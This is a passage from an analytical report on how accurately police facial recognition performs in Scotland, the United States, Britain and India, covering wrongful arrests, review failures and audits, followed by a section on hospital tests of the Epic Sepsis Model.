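A stored picture can be as poor as the probe image searched against it. In March 2025 Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, published the *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies*, carried out with the Scottish police inspectorate. The review drew on staff interviews, site visits and a count of searches for the year to March 2024. It found that 4,006 searches produced 81 matches or leads, a success rate of 2.02%, and concluded that the technology is of "limited overall effectiveness".

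The 2% figure combines searches of two databases that police use differently. The Police National Database produced 57 leads from 3,813 searches (1.5%). The Child Abuse Image Database, which helps officers investigate online abuse, produced 24 from 193 (12%).

The review describes the other 98% of searches as failing to produce "any potential matches", but across British forces, 56% of searches of the same national database returned a potential match before the police raised the threshold in 2024. The most likely explanation is that the Scottish count covers only matches that staff accepted as leads, while the British figure includes any search that returned a face. If so, the 98% includes searches whose results reviewers rejected, and is therefore not the software's failure rate.

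Plastow's team found a problem with the quality of custody photographs on Police Scotland's own criminal history system, which may cause searches to miss people the police have already photographed. FutureScot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* also links image quality to how well searches work. But the review did not measure how many matches were missed because of poor photographs. Some of the people searched for had probably never been in custody, and Police Scotland removes the pictures of people who were arrested but not convicted, unless they have earlier convictions. Both would lower the success rate even if every photograph were sharp.

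The commissioner advised Police Scotland to improve the resolution of its custody images before joining the Home Office's new matching system. Assistant Chief Constable Steve Johnson told Computer Weekly that the force was already working on this. The force could estimate the effect of image quality by rephotographing a sample of people already on file, adding the new pictures to a test copy of the database, and repeating searches for those people with CCTV stills.

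Staff who used the searches agreed that they were useful, especially in child abuse cases, but Police Scotland collected no data to test this. One valuable lead in a serious case may justify many fruitless searches, but judging whether it does would require a record of the cases.

### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

A reviewer's task is hard because the software has already removed the faces that look obviously wrong. White, Dunn and colleagues measured how often people make errors in this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using lists of faces that a passport fraud system had drawn from a large database. Participants had to decide whether the person in a new photograph appeared on the list and, if so, which face it was. They made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children.

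The researchers then compared students with passport officers who used the system in their daily work, and the two groups were equally accurate. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, were 20 percentage points more accurate. Daily use of the software did not make people good at the task, so an assurance that "a trained operator" checks every result needs more detail about the operator's training.

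The experiment used passport photographs, which are better than most crime-scene stills, so police reviewers may face a harder task. But current algorithms rank the right person first more often than those of 2015 did, which helps when that person is in the database. When the person is absent, a better algorithm or a larger database may produce more convincing lookalikes.

A machine's suggestion can also change what people accept as a match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some were first shown a decision that the faces did or did not match, and were told it came from a computer or another person. The decision shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale, whichever source was named. Their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones did not change, so they were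 still looking at the faces, but they were readier to say yes when told that the faces matched and no when told that they did not.

When police use facial recognition, the reviewer normally sees a face after the software has proposed it. A reviewer who is more willing to accept the software's suggestions will approve more of its mistakes as well as more of its correct answers. The reviewer's judgement is then not independent of the software's, so multiplying their error rates would understate how often both are wrong.

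People and software work well together if they judge separately. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) found that combining one forensic examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm gave more accurate results than combining two examiners' ratings. The test used pairs of faces, so it does not show how examiners would perform on a long list. But it suggests that police could improve their reviews at little cost by hiding the scores and the ranking until the reviewer has recorded a judgement on each face.

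### Detroit's 96%

In June 2020 James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, told a public meeting that if his officers relied on the software alone, it would misidentify people about 96% of the time. He added that relying on it alone would break the department's policy. The figure was his estimate from experience, not a test result, but campaigners have quoted it as the technology's error rate.

His estimate is plausible for a search without a threshold, which always returns somebody. The share of such searches in which the first face is the right one is:

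share correct = share of people searched for who are in the database × share of those whom the software ranks first

How good a result of 4% is depends on how many of the people searched for were in the database. If 40% were, the software would have ranked the right person first in only 10% of the searches for them, which would be poor even for bad CCTV. If only 4.2% were, it would have succeeded in 95% of those searches, which would be excellent. Craig's remark fits both cases, so it is not a measure of the software's TPIR or its false positive identification rate (FPIR). It also leaves out the human checks, so it is not a measure of the whole procedure.

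Those checks had already failed in the case of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb. In 2018 a thief took watches from a Shinola shop in the city. Michigan State Police used a still from the shop's security video to search a database that included driving licence photographs. The search returned an old licence photograph of Williams, though not as the top match. An examiner sent it to Detroit police in a report marked as an investigative lead and not a positive identification.

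Detroit detectives then put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She had not seen the theft, only the same video. When she picked Williams, the police treated her choice as an identification. They arrested him in January 2020 in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. The algorithms came from NEC and Rank One, which regularly score highly in NIST's tests.

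A line-up is risky after a face search even when the witness was present at the crime. Police normally suspect the person they put in a line-up for reasons other than appearance, such as a tip or a fingerprint, so a witness who picks that person adds new evidence. After a face search, the suspect is there because he looks like the culprit, while the others are there only to fill the line-up. The witness may pick him because of the same resemblance, so an innocent person found by a face search is more likely to be picked than one the police found in another way.

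Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000. Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone based on a face search result alone, or put someone identified by a face search in a photographic line-up without other evidence linking them to the crime. These limits address the failures in Williams's case. The police also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which they had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit could show how common such failures were, since it uses police files and so can include people who never found a lawyer.

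### Arrests that became public

No American agency counts wrongful arrests that followed a face search. CaraComp, citing the Innocence Project, reports at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them of Black people. That count is out of date, because *The Washington Post* had identified eight wrongful arrests by January 2025 and several more have come to light since.

New York police arrested Trevis Williams, 36, in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. "The guy they were looking for was [5-foot-6], and I'm 6-2," he told reporters, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Facial recognition software compares faces and has no information about height, but an officer with the witness's description could have noticed the eight-inch difference.

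In another case, a Tennessee woman spent 108 days in jail after a face match by police in Fargo, North Dakota, according to a headline in CaraComp's series on such cases. McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating candidate results as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate. These cases, which include at least two people in Jacksonville, bring the known total to about a dozen.

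A dozen publicized wrongful arrests cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police have run or how many innocent people they arrested without publicity. Defendants often do not learn that a face search led police to them, and some may plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail. The count of known cases is therefore a minimum, and a rise in it may reflect closer attention from lawyers and reporters as well as more mistakes.

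The racial pattern is more informative than the total, but it doesn't show which step went wrong. Six of seven is far above the Black share of the American population. The software may make more false matches for Black people. Police may also run more searches for Black suspects, use databases in which Black people are overrepresented, or check some leads less carefully. Separating these causes would require records of the searches that didn't lead to an arrest.

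### A third of New York's searches

The largest recent American check on human review of facial recognition searches took place in New York. According to CaraComp, which relies on the local news site Patch, the police department's intelligence division ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, and about a third of them, roughly 8,700, went ahead without review by a supervisor. The Department of Investigation made 17 recommendations.

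Department policy describes a match as "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest". A supervisor's review helps check that staff follow the rules, for example by catching a stand-in photograph before it leads to a suspect. The omitted reviews may have caused no harm if the searches were sound or detectives checked the leads later. But the department cannot count supervisor review as a safeguard in the cases where it was skipped.

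The audit measured whether staff followed procedure, so its figures of 26,000 searches and a third without review do not show how many searches named the right person. Dividing the one publicised wrongful arrest of 2025 by the 26,000 searches gives 0.004%, but that percentage means little because the denominator includes searches that returned nothing usable and the numerator includes only the mistake that became news. To find out how often police arrested the wrong person, an auditor would need to check a random sample of the searches that led to an arrest, using evidence other than the face match.

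### What the British inspectors found

In its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the Home Office defended the use of the biased software by citing police confidence that "established training, processes and operational practices" protected the public. It also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), with support from the Forensic Science Regulator, to inspect how police were using the searches.

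The inspectors' report, published on 11 November 2026, covers retrospective searches by police forces and the National Crime Agency, but not live facial recognition. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the *Guardian*'s account, some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence, not evidence, and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew of the result but did not always gather enough supporting evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied on a result so heavily that they took "inappropriate investigative action".

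These findings undermine the Home Office's defence. The checks can protect people from the software's bias only if investigators carry them out. An officer who treats a possible match as evidence exposes the person named to that bias.

The inspectors' words "some" and "a small number" do not show how often this happens. Interviews and case files can establish that a failure occurs, but estimating how often it occurs requires a random sample of searches with known outcomes. The inspection is strong evidence that the safeguards are unreliable, but it gives little indication of how many people they have failed.

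Police run so many searches that even rare failures matter. Of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, about 215,600 returned at least one possible match. If investigators acted on one in 1,000 of those without adequate checks, about 216 people a year could be at risk of a wrongful visit or arrest. That rate is hypothetical, but the inspectorate's findings do not rule it out.

Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police remained committed to "ethical, proportionate and responsible use". He said the police were pleased that the inspectors had recognised the technology's possibilities. In the statement quoted by Bot Mutiny, he did not dispute the findings about investigators or say how the police would address them.

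In 2025 the inspectorate had urged forces to make more use of these searches, and police chiefs welcomed the advice, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Kathryn Stone, one of the inspectors, now wants clearer legislation and stronger national standards, and says that decisions must remain "subject to human judgment". Pete Fussey, the former independent reviewer of the London police's trials, pointed out that the law already requires meaningful human scrutiny. An investigator who accepts the computer's suggestion at face value does not meet that requirement.

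Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch criticised officers for treating a result as evidence "rather than a probability score". Her concern about wrongful arrests fits the findings, but a similarity score is not a probability, so officers who treated it as one could still be overconfident.

### Searches without outcomes

Measuring the error rate in the field would require a record of each search that includes the probe image and any edits to it, the candidate list, the threshold, the reviewer's decision, the further enquiries and the outcome of the case. An auditor could then calculate what share of the leads were right and find the step where the wrong ones got through.

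British police do not have such a record. The inspectors found that officers do not always log their searches, according to CaraComp, so someone may become a suspect with no record of why. If some searches go unlogged, the 291,341 figure is an undercount. The data protection regulator's audits also found that forces needed clearer records of what images they used and where these came from, and that they complied better with the rules for live facial recognition than with those for retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

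Missing records can also bias an accuracy figure. Suppose a force logs 1,000 searches and learns the outcome of 100, of which 95 led to the right person. It could advertise an accuracy of 95%. But it is more likely to learn the outcome when a lead ends in a conviction than when a detective drops it. If 300 of the other 900 searches sent officers to the wrong person, counting them would lower the figure to 95 of 400, or 24%.

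Even a complete log would leave two problems. In unsolved cases, nobody knows who was in the picture, so the police cannot tell whether a search missed a person who was in the database or rightly found nobody. In solved cases, the search may have influenced the outcome. A line-up built around the software's candidate can lead to an arrest and then a guilty plea, and the match would be logged as correct. The ground truth has to come from evidence that the match did not influence, such as DNA, phone records or a confirmed alibi.

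## India: figures known through courts and information requests

Much of what outsiders know about the accuracy of police facial recognition in India comes from court cases and requests for public records, whereas British police publish counts of their alerts and a national laboratory tests the software they use. Indian judges have ordered police to report results in affidavits (sworn written statements), and campaigners have used the Right to Information Act of 2005 (RTI), which lets citizens ask public bodies for their records. Many of the requests came from the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights group in New Delhi. When Biometric Update wrote about the Delhi Police's algorithm in 2022, it was not publicly known whether anyone had submitted it to NIST for testing.

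The two best-known Indian figures, 2% and 80%, both come from the Delhi Police, and neither is an accuracy rate.

### Missing children and the 2%

Delhi's system began as a way to find missing children. In early 2018 the Delhi High Court told the police to try facial recognition for two weeks and report the results in an affidavit, according to Business Standard's *Police to try using software to track missing children*. The children's charity Bachpan Bachao Andolan had offered to supply software for free. In April the police compared 45,000 children in children's homes with the records of missing children, and within four days the software had recognised 2,930 of them, or 6.5%, NewsMobile reported.

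On 23 August 2018, in a case brought by the brother of a missing woman, Delhi Police's lawyer, Rahul Mehra, called the force's facial recognition software "not good" and told the High Court that it produced "only two per cent match". NDTV's report, *2 Percent Accuracy In Delhi Police Facial Recognition Software, Court Told* (2018), presented this match rate as an accuracy rate in its headline. *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology*, an explainer by IFF staff members Tripathi and Jain, also presented it as an accuracy rate.

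In January 2019 the judges called it "most unacceptable" that the software had not helped solve a single missing-child case, according to India TV. More than 5,000 children who had disappeared from Delhi over three years were still untraced. Marda (2020), in *View*, noted that the reported figure was below 1% by August 2019.

A match rate among missing people depends on how many of them are in the reference database. Here, a missing child could be matched only after reaching a children's home and being photographed. A child who was working in a stranger's house, or who had died, would not be in the database. If 3% of the missing people were in it, a match rate of 2% would mean that the software found two-thirds of those it could have found. If half were in it, the same rate would mean that the software found one in 25. Mehra's figure, like the Detroit police chief's 96%, does not separate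 the software's failures from searches for people who were not in the database.

In *Sadhan Haldar Versus The State NCT of Delhi & Ors* (2018), a case about a girl who vanished in 2014 at the age of 13, the Delhi High Court ordered the police to list how many children had gone missing in each district since January 2016 and how many they had traced. That table would supply part of the missing information, the number of children to search for, but not the number whose pictures were on file. The police could have tested the software directly by checking whether it matched old and new photographs of children who had already been reunited with their families by other means.

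The software's recognition of 2,930 children in April 2018 seems to conflict with a court's complaint nine months later that it had solved nothing. The count and the complaint may concern different children, because children's homes shelter children from outside Delhi, while the court was asking about children who had disappeared from the city. A match also solves a case only once a family confirms it, and "recognised" may mean only that the software proposed a name.

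Marda writes that the software had trouble telling boys from girls, which is better evidence that it was weak. Matching a missing boy with a girl in a children's home is an error whether or not the boy's picture is in the database, so this complaint, unlike the 2% figure, concerns the quality of the matches. Poor results with children are unsurprising, since even much newer software, such as Clearview AI's, often misses young teenagers.

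### From missing children to protesters

The police widened the system's use without waiting for better results. In December 2019 they ran footage of protests against a new citizenship law through the software and screened the crowd at a rally held by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to The Free Press Journal's *Delhi Police uses facial recognition software to identify 'habitual protesters'*. In 2020 they told the IFF that they had obtained the software under the court's direction on missing children but were also using it for investigations. These investigations came to cover the riots in northeast Delhi that year, the violence at the Red Fort in 2021 and the riots in the Jahangirpuri district in 2022.

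The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) asked the Delhi Police how accurate their facial recognition system was, whether it had led to arrests and which databases it searched. The police refused to answer, citing the exemption for commercial confidence and trade secrets in the Right to Information (RTI) Act (MediaNama, 2020). Kolkata's police refused similar questions under an exemption for intelligence and security organisations. The Delhi refusal protected the software's supplier, Innefu Labs, more clearly than it protected any investigation. A police force that accepts the commercial confidence argument can withhold a product's error rate from the people it searches for because disclosure might embarrass the supplier.

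What a request can uncover also depends on its questions. Jain's *RTI to Delhi Police on Facial Recognition* gives the text of one request, which has eleven questions on matters such as the legal basis, cost, databases and staff with access. None asks for an error rate, but the request does ask for the tender and the contract with Innefu, which could contain an accuracy requirement. Such a clause would show what accuracy the police had demanded, but a test on delivery would be needed to show whether the software met it.

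### The 80% rule

After the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) appealed to the Central Information Commission, which hears disputes under the Right to Information Act, the Delhi Police sent replies dated 25 July 2022. The police disclosed that they treat matches above 80% similarity as positive. They label matches below 80% "false positives" but may still pursue them with "corroborative evidence". They compare faces against photographs of convicts and people in police dossiers. The police did not explain in these replies why they chose 80%.

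The Delhi Police use the term "false positive" in a way that would prevent anyone from calculating an error rate from their records. Testers use it for a match above the threshold that turns out to be the wrong person. The Delhi Police apply it to any result below the threshold, before anyone has established who is in the picture. A stranger who scores 85 would therefore count as a positive, while the real culprit, scoring 75 in a blurred image, would count as a false positive.

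The 80% threshold also makes little difference to who may come under investigation. Police told the IFF that they carry out "empirical investigation" of a positive match before taking legal action, so results above and below the threshold both need further evidence. If officers can follow up any candidate, the search works much as it would without a threshold. Tripathi and Jain warn that people who share features with relatives or others in their community could become suspects in this way. The further evidence may protect them, but its quality then matters more than the threshold.

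No one can infer how often Delhi's matches are wrong from the threshold alone, because developers choose their own score scales. Divij Joshi, who researches the law of facial recognition, told WIRED in *The Low Threshold for Face Recognition in New Delhi* (2022) that the threshold was virtually meaningless because accuracy depends on the test conditions and the benchmark pictures.

Several newsrooms nevertheless treated the 80% threshold as an accuracy rate. The Indian Express (2022), reporting the replies on 17 August, wrote that the police considered a match positive "if there was an accuracy rate of 80 per cent". Deccan Herald repeated "80 per cent accuracy". WIRED did the same in the article that quotes Joshi, and compared the 80% with a 99.5% hit rate in NIST's tests of airport matching and the 34.7% figure from *Gender Shades*, which did not test face matching.

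National Herald's *Delhi police's 80% match of facial recognition to catch accused* came closest to the right explanation. It identified the 80% as a similarity score but treated the remaining 20% as a margin of error. The replies don't support critics' claim that the system is wrong one time in five, and they wouldn't support a police claim that it is right four times in five.

The IFF also learned that the Delhi Police had not carried out a privacy impact assessment, a written review of whom a system might harm and how. Such a review can contain evidence about accuracy, as Essex Police's equality review did, though it is not an accuracy test. The Delhi Police have no equivalent document that a citizen could request.

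Information requests therefore worked as a partial audit. They exposed the threshold, the odd labels, the source of the photographs and the missing assessment, none of which the police had disclosed. They could not produce an error rate, because the Act gives access to records but does not oblige a force to run a test. The police also withheld the number of arrests that had followed from matches, on the grounds that releasing it could impede investigations, according to Deccan Herald.

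### Telangana's other 80%

An 80% figure from the southern state of Telangana measures something different. The state's technology agency had built a system to check the identity of people voting remotely, and the IFF asked how accurate it was. According to MediaNama, the agency replied that the system had identified voters with 80% accuracy and that the other 20% of cases had failed because of the quality of the stored photographs.

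This appears to be a success rate for one-to-one comparisons. If so, the system failed to recognise one genuine voter in five, and would have turned away or delayed about 2,000 of 10,000 remote voters. The agency said it had found no bugs and so had taken no steps to improve the accuracy. But a bad photograph on file can also cause the system to fail a voter, even when the software has no bugs.

The figure also leaves out the error that matters most in an election, accepting an impostor as the voter. The agency could have raised its 80% by lowering the match threshold, but the system would then have accepted more impostors. For the 2020 Hyderabad city elections, officials replaced the face check with a system based on Aadhaar, India's national identity number, and then abandoned remote voting altogether for logistical reasons.

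Telangana's police use facial recognition too. Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan Hyderabad* found dozens of videos, filmed between November 2019 and July 2021, that appear to show officers photographing people in the street with tablets and refusing to explain why. S.Q. Masood, an activist whom police photographed in this way, challenged the state's use of the technology in the Telangana High Court. His case concerns the police, not the voting system, so it would not test the 80% figure.

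### A match as evidence

In the Jahangirpuri case, the police went beyond using matches as leads. Sinha reported in the Indian Express that they had charged 37 people over the riots of April 2022 and had taken more than 25 of them to a forensic laboratory to compare their faces with CCTV footage. The police photographed the accused in the same poses as the people in the footage to "achieve maximum accuracy", and planned to present the images in court.

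Matching the pose removes a main reason a guilty person might score low, but it can also raise the score of an innocent person who looks like the rioter. A court would need to know how often strangers score as high in the same pose. The laboratory could estimate this by photographing, say, 100 uninvolved people of similar age and build and running the same comparison. If facial recognition had first picked out the accused, the second comparison would also be partly circular, because it would measure the same resemblance again.

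Trials are slow to check whether a facial recognition match was right. The Wire's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* describes a man it calls Ali, whom police arrested in March 2020 after the riots in northeast Delhi, in a case that depended on facial recognition. He spent more than four and a half years in custody before a court granted him bail. Bail does not settle whether the match was right, so his case counts neither for nor against the software until a court examines the evidence.

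### The case the police make

After Delhi police used facial recognition on videos of a rally where people allegedly shouted anti-Muslim slogans, The Hindu reported that officers thought the system could marginally narrow down suspects at best. Police have claimed more for it as the camera network has grown. According to police data in The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project*, the system helped solve 16 cases in the Sarai Rohilla area, 13 in Bara Hindu Rao and smaller numbers elsewhere. These may be real successes, but without the number of searches and the number of wrong leads, they cannot show how reliable a match is.

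When the home minister, Amit Shah, opened the latest phase of the network in February 2026, the police had 2,100 AI-enabled cameras working and planned to add 10,000, according to The News Minute's *Explained*. About 25,000 cameras now feed into the network. Accounts differ on the size of the reference database. In 2025 a senior officer said it covered over 20,000 known criminals, while other reports that year and since put it at 300,000 or 350,000 records. One trade report also claimed a processing speed of nearly a million records in 200 milliseconds.

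The size of the database strongly affects how many innocent people a live camera flags. The National Physical Laboratory tested NEC's software in the street. Its scaling formula predicts that, at a threshold of 0.60, the software would flag about one innocent passer-by in 3,000 with a database of 20,000 images, and one in 170 with 350,000. Delhi's software may be better or worse than NEC's, but the uncertainty over the size of Delhi's database alone makes a 17-fold difference to the rate.

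Hyderabad, Kolkata, Bengaluru, Ahmedabad and Lucknow have also been building "Safe City" camera networks. The IFF had counted at least 124 government facial recognition projects across India by 2022. The National Crime Records Bureau has been planning a nationwide system that Fortune (2022) expected to be among the largest in the world. If that system pools the states' records, it will need a stricter match threshold than any one city's system to keep false matches at the same level.

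### 2,873 people at Jantar Mantar

The largest public test of Delhi's system came in July 2026, at student protests over leaked exam papers. After clashes on 20 July, police placed four live facial recognition units at the entrances and exits of the protest site at Jantar Mantar, in central Delhi. Police were looking for wanted people and habitual offenders who might "infiltrate the protest", according to The Pioneer's *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar* (2026). An officer told The Week (2026) that the system was "a strong deterrent".

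In August the police told the Supreme Court that the units had identified 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July, 92 of whom were linked to more than ten cases each. According to Roy, in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, the police said the system did not build profiles of peaceful protesters and held details only of people accused of serious offences. Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch 'criminals'* reported that the police described a match as only a starting point and said that, before taking any action, officers would confirm in the field who the person was and whether they had been at the site.

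Delhi's four units raised almost the same number of alerts in a week as London's cameras did in more than nine months of 2026, when they raised 2,878 from 4.6 million faces. Perhaps a much larger share of the protesters than of London's shoppers had police records, or perhaps Delhi's system flagged people much more freely, with a looser threshold or a longer list. Knowing how many faces Delhi's units scanned would help to distinguish these explanations.

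The police's results also do not support their claim that the system looks only for dangerous people. An official told Madhyamam that 989 of the 2,873 were suspected of heinous offences. The other 1,884, almost two-thirds, fell into a residual category of other offences, some of which may be serious, according to *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a summary of the case by the exam-preparation site Civilsdaily.

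### Twenty-five people who were in jail

In early September, journalists checked the names of 205 people the system had flagged against police, jail and court records. All 205 were accused of murder, attempted murder, rape or sexual offences against children. Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reported that at least 25 of them had been in jail when the system placed them at the protest. Civilsdaily gives the fullest breakdown, and Patrika (2026), a Hindi news outlet, gives the same sample size.

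This audit is clever because it needs no access to the software or the cameras. It checks matches against prison records, since someone held in Tihar jail cannot be on camera at Jantar Mantar at the same time. The method relies on the jail records being right, and it cannot show whether the system named the wrong person because it matched the face badly or because the database had the wrong name under the photograph.

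At least 25 of the 205 flags that had been checked, or 12%, were wrong. Outlook's summary compares the 25 with all 2,873 people flagged, which gives 0.9%, but nobody had checked the other 2,668. In London, 0.6% of alerts in 2026 were false.

Even the 12% is a minimum. A wrong flag that names somebody who is free looks the same in the jail records as a correct one, so the check finds only the errors that happen to fall on prisoners. If wrong flags fall on jailed and free people in proportion to their numbers in the database, then

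share of flags that are wrong = share of flags naming a prisoner ÷ share of listed people who are in jail

The second share is unknown, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Listed people in jail | Share of the 205 flags that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 15% | 81% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 100% | 12% |

The pattern across offences fits this explanation. Of the 101 flagged people accused of murder, 17 were in jail, compared with four of the 67 accused of rape or child sexual offences. People accused of murder are probably more likely to be in custody, so more of the mistakes involving them would show up. The police could fill in the table within days, because they hold the database and can ask the prisons who was in jail.

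The sample does not represent all 2,873 flags, because the journalists chose people accused of the most serious crimes. The dates also suggest that the errors were unevenly spread over time. The system flagged 21 of the 25 people on 25 July, when The Week was already reporting more than 2,500 identifications. If most of those came earlier, there may have been a change on the 25th, such as a new threshold or an added set of records.

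### What happens to the names

On 1 September the Supreme Court quashed the police cases arising from the protests but allowed the government to proceed against the 2,873 people. The police's assurance about field verification is therefore the main protection for anyone the system named by mistake. Verification would easily clear the 25 prisoners, but the police had not checked the names against the jails' registers before giving the court the total in August, three weeks after the last flag, as a count of people they had "identified".

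Someone wrongly on the list has few ways to find out. India has no law specifically on facial recognition, and the Delhi system operates under a police order of 9 June 2022. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets government agencies process data without consent for functions authorised by law or for the security of the state, according to The News Minute. Outsiders can sometimes find errors, as the journalists did, but their check was possible only because the police had released names or enough detail to trace people.

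A.A. Rahim, a member of the upper house of Parliament, has asked the Supreme Court to stop biometric surveillance of peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law on it. The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reports that the petition relies on an RTI reply confirming that the police had done no privacy impact assessment. The petition also asks the court to make the authorities disclose the technologies, databases and suppliers, and let people see and delete their data. Those disclosures would not show how often matches are correct unless the police also filed the result of the field check on each of the 2,873 names, including the ones they dropped.

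## Sepsis prediction: checking a vendor's model against hospital records

Researchers have tested the Epic Sepsis Model against records from more than two dozen American hospitals. These records include the patients an alarm missed. Results for the first version ranged from worse than guessing to as good as Epic had claimed.

### What the model takes in

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, a formula that weights items from a patient's electronic record and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. The items include whether the patient has been given antibiotics. Epic built the formula on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems that it did not name. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes (published accounts differ) while the patient is in hospital.

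Each hospital sets its own alert threshold. Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

The best-known test is Wong, Otles and colleagues' *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). It covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The study counted a stay as sepsis if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the CDC, the US public health agency, or had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one failing organ within six hours of one another. In total, 2,552 stays (7%) met this definition.

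The published counts at a threshold of 6 are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to check 8.3 flagged patients on average to find one with sepsis. Its overall accuracy was 80%, lower than the 93% a model would get by never flagging anyone. The AUC was 0.63 over the whole stay, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic reported. The researchers also tested windows of 4 to 24 hours.

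Even the 843 cases overstate what the model could have added, because staff gave most of those patients antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 did not get them in time, so the model raised about 38 alerts for each patient with sepsis whom staff were treating late. It flagged about 22 patients a day and found about four a week who needed faster treatment.

The 183 patients were 7% of all the sepsis cases. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, instead reported that the model found only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. That rate has a smaller denominator, the number of patients clinicians missed, and cannot be calculated from the 183 alone.

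Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital does before using the model. It said their threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. That is a fair point about the false alarms, but 6 is within Epic's recommended range, and a higher threshold would have missed more than two-thirds of the cases. The objection also does not affect the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

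Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The claim is reasonable if staff would have acted on the alerts, but they would have had to find those patients among the nearly 7,000 the model flagged.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

Karandeep Singh objected to Epic's use of billed cases because billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. Epic had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. According to the University of Michigan, the model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

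Later evidence fits this explanation. In 2023, Cull and colleagues tested the same version at another hospital, identified sepsis cases by diagnosis codes, and got an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The hospitals also differ, so the definition of sepsis may not explain the whole gap.

The other main possible explanation is *label leakage*, in which a model's inputs contain traces of the answer. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders antibiotics. At a quarter past two the model's score jumps, partly because antibiotics are among its inputs. At three o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test that accepts any warning before three counts this as a success, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score rose.

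To measure how much of the model's accuracy came from such warnings, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues scored 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They kept the threshold at 6 and changed only the cutoff time after which they ignored the model's scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
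|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. (Lactate builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen.) In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria.

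In the last row, the model was no better than chance. About 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, so staff would get the same 5% positive predictive value by picking patients at random. Flagging one patient in five at random would also catch one case in five.

The 2021 study's figure of 0.63 still included some warnings about patients whom doctors were already treating, although the university's press release said the researchers had removed alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Kamran and colleagues describe that study as using the scores from before the onset of sepsis, which is the middle row of the table, and their own figure for that row is almost the same, at 0.62.

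Leakage does not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because the record holds less information early in a stay and any model would do worse with it. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no data on doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If having less data also accounts for nine of the 15 points Epic's model lost, the other six probably come from its reliance on what clinicians had ordered. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

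The strictest cut-off may be too strict, because a doctor who orders a lactate test has not necessarily decided to treat. When the researchers excluded only the scores that came after an order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55, a little better than chance but far below any figure Epic had published.

### Nine hospitals, nine results

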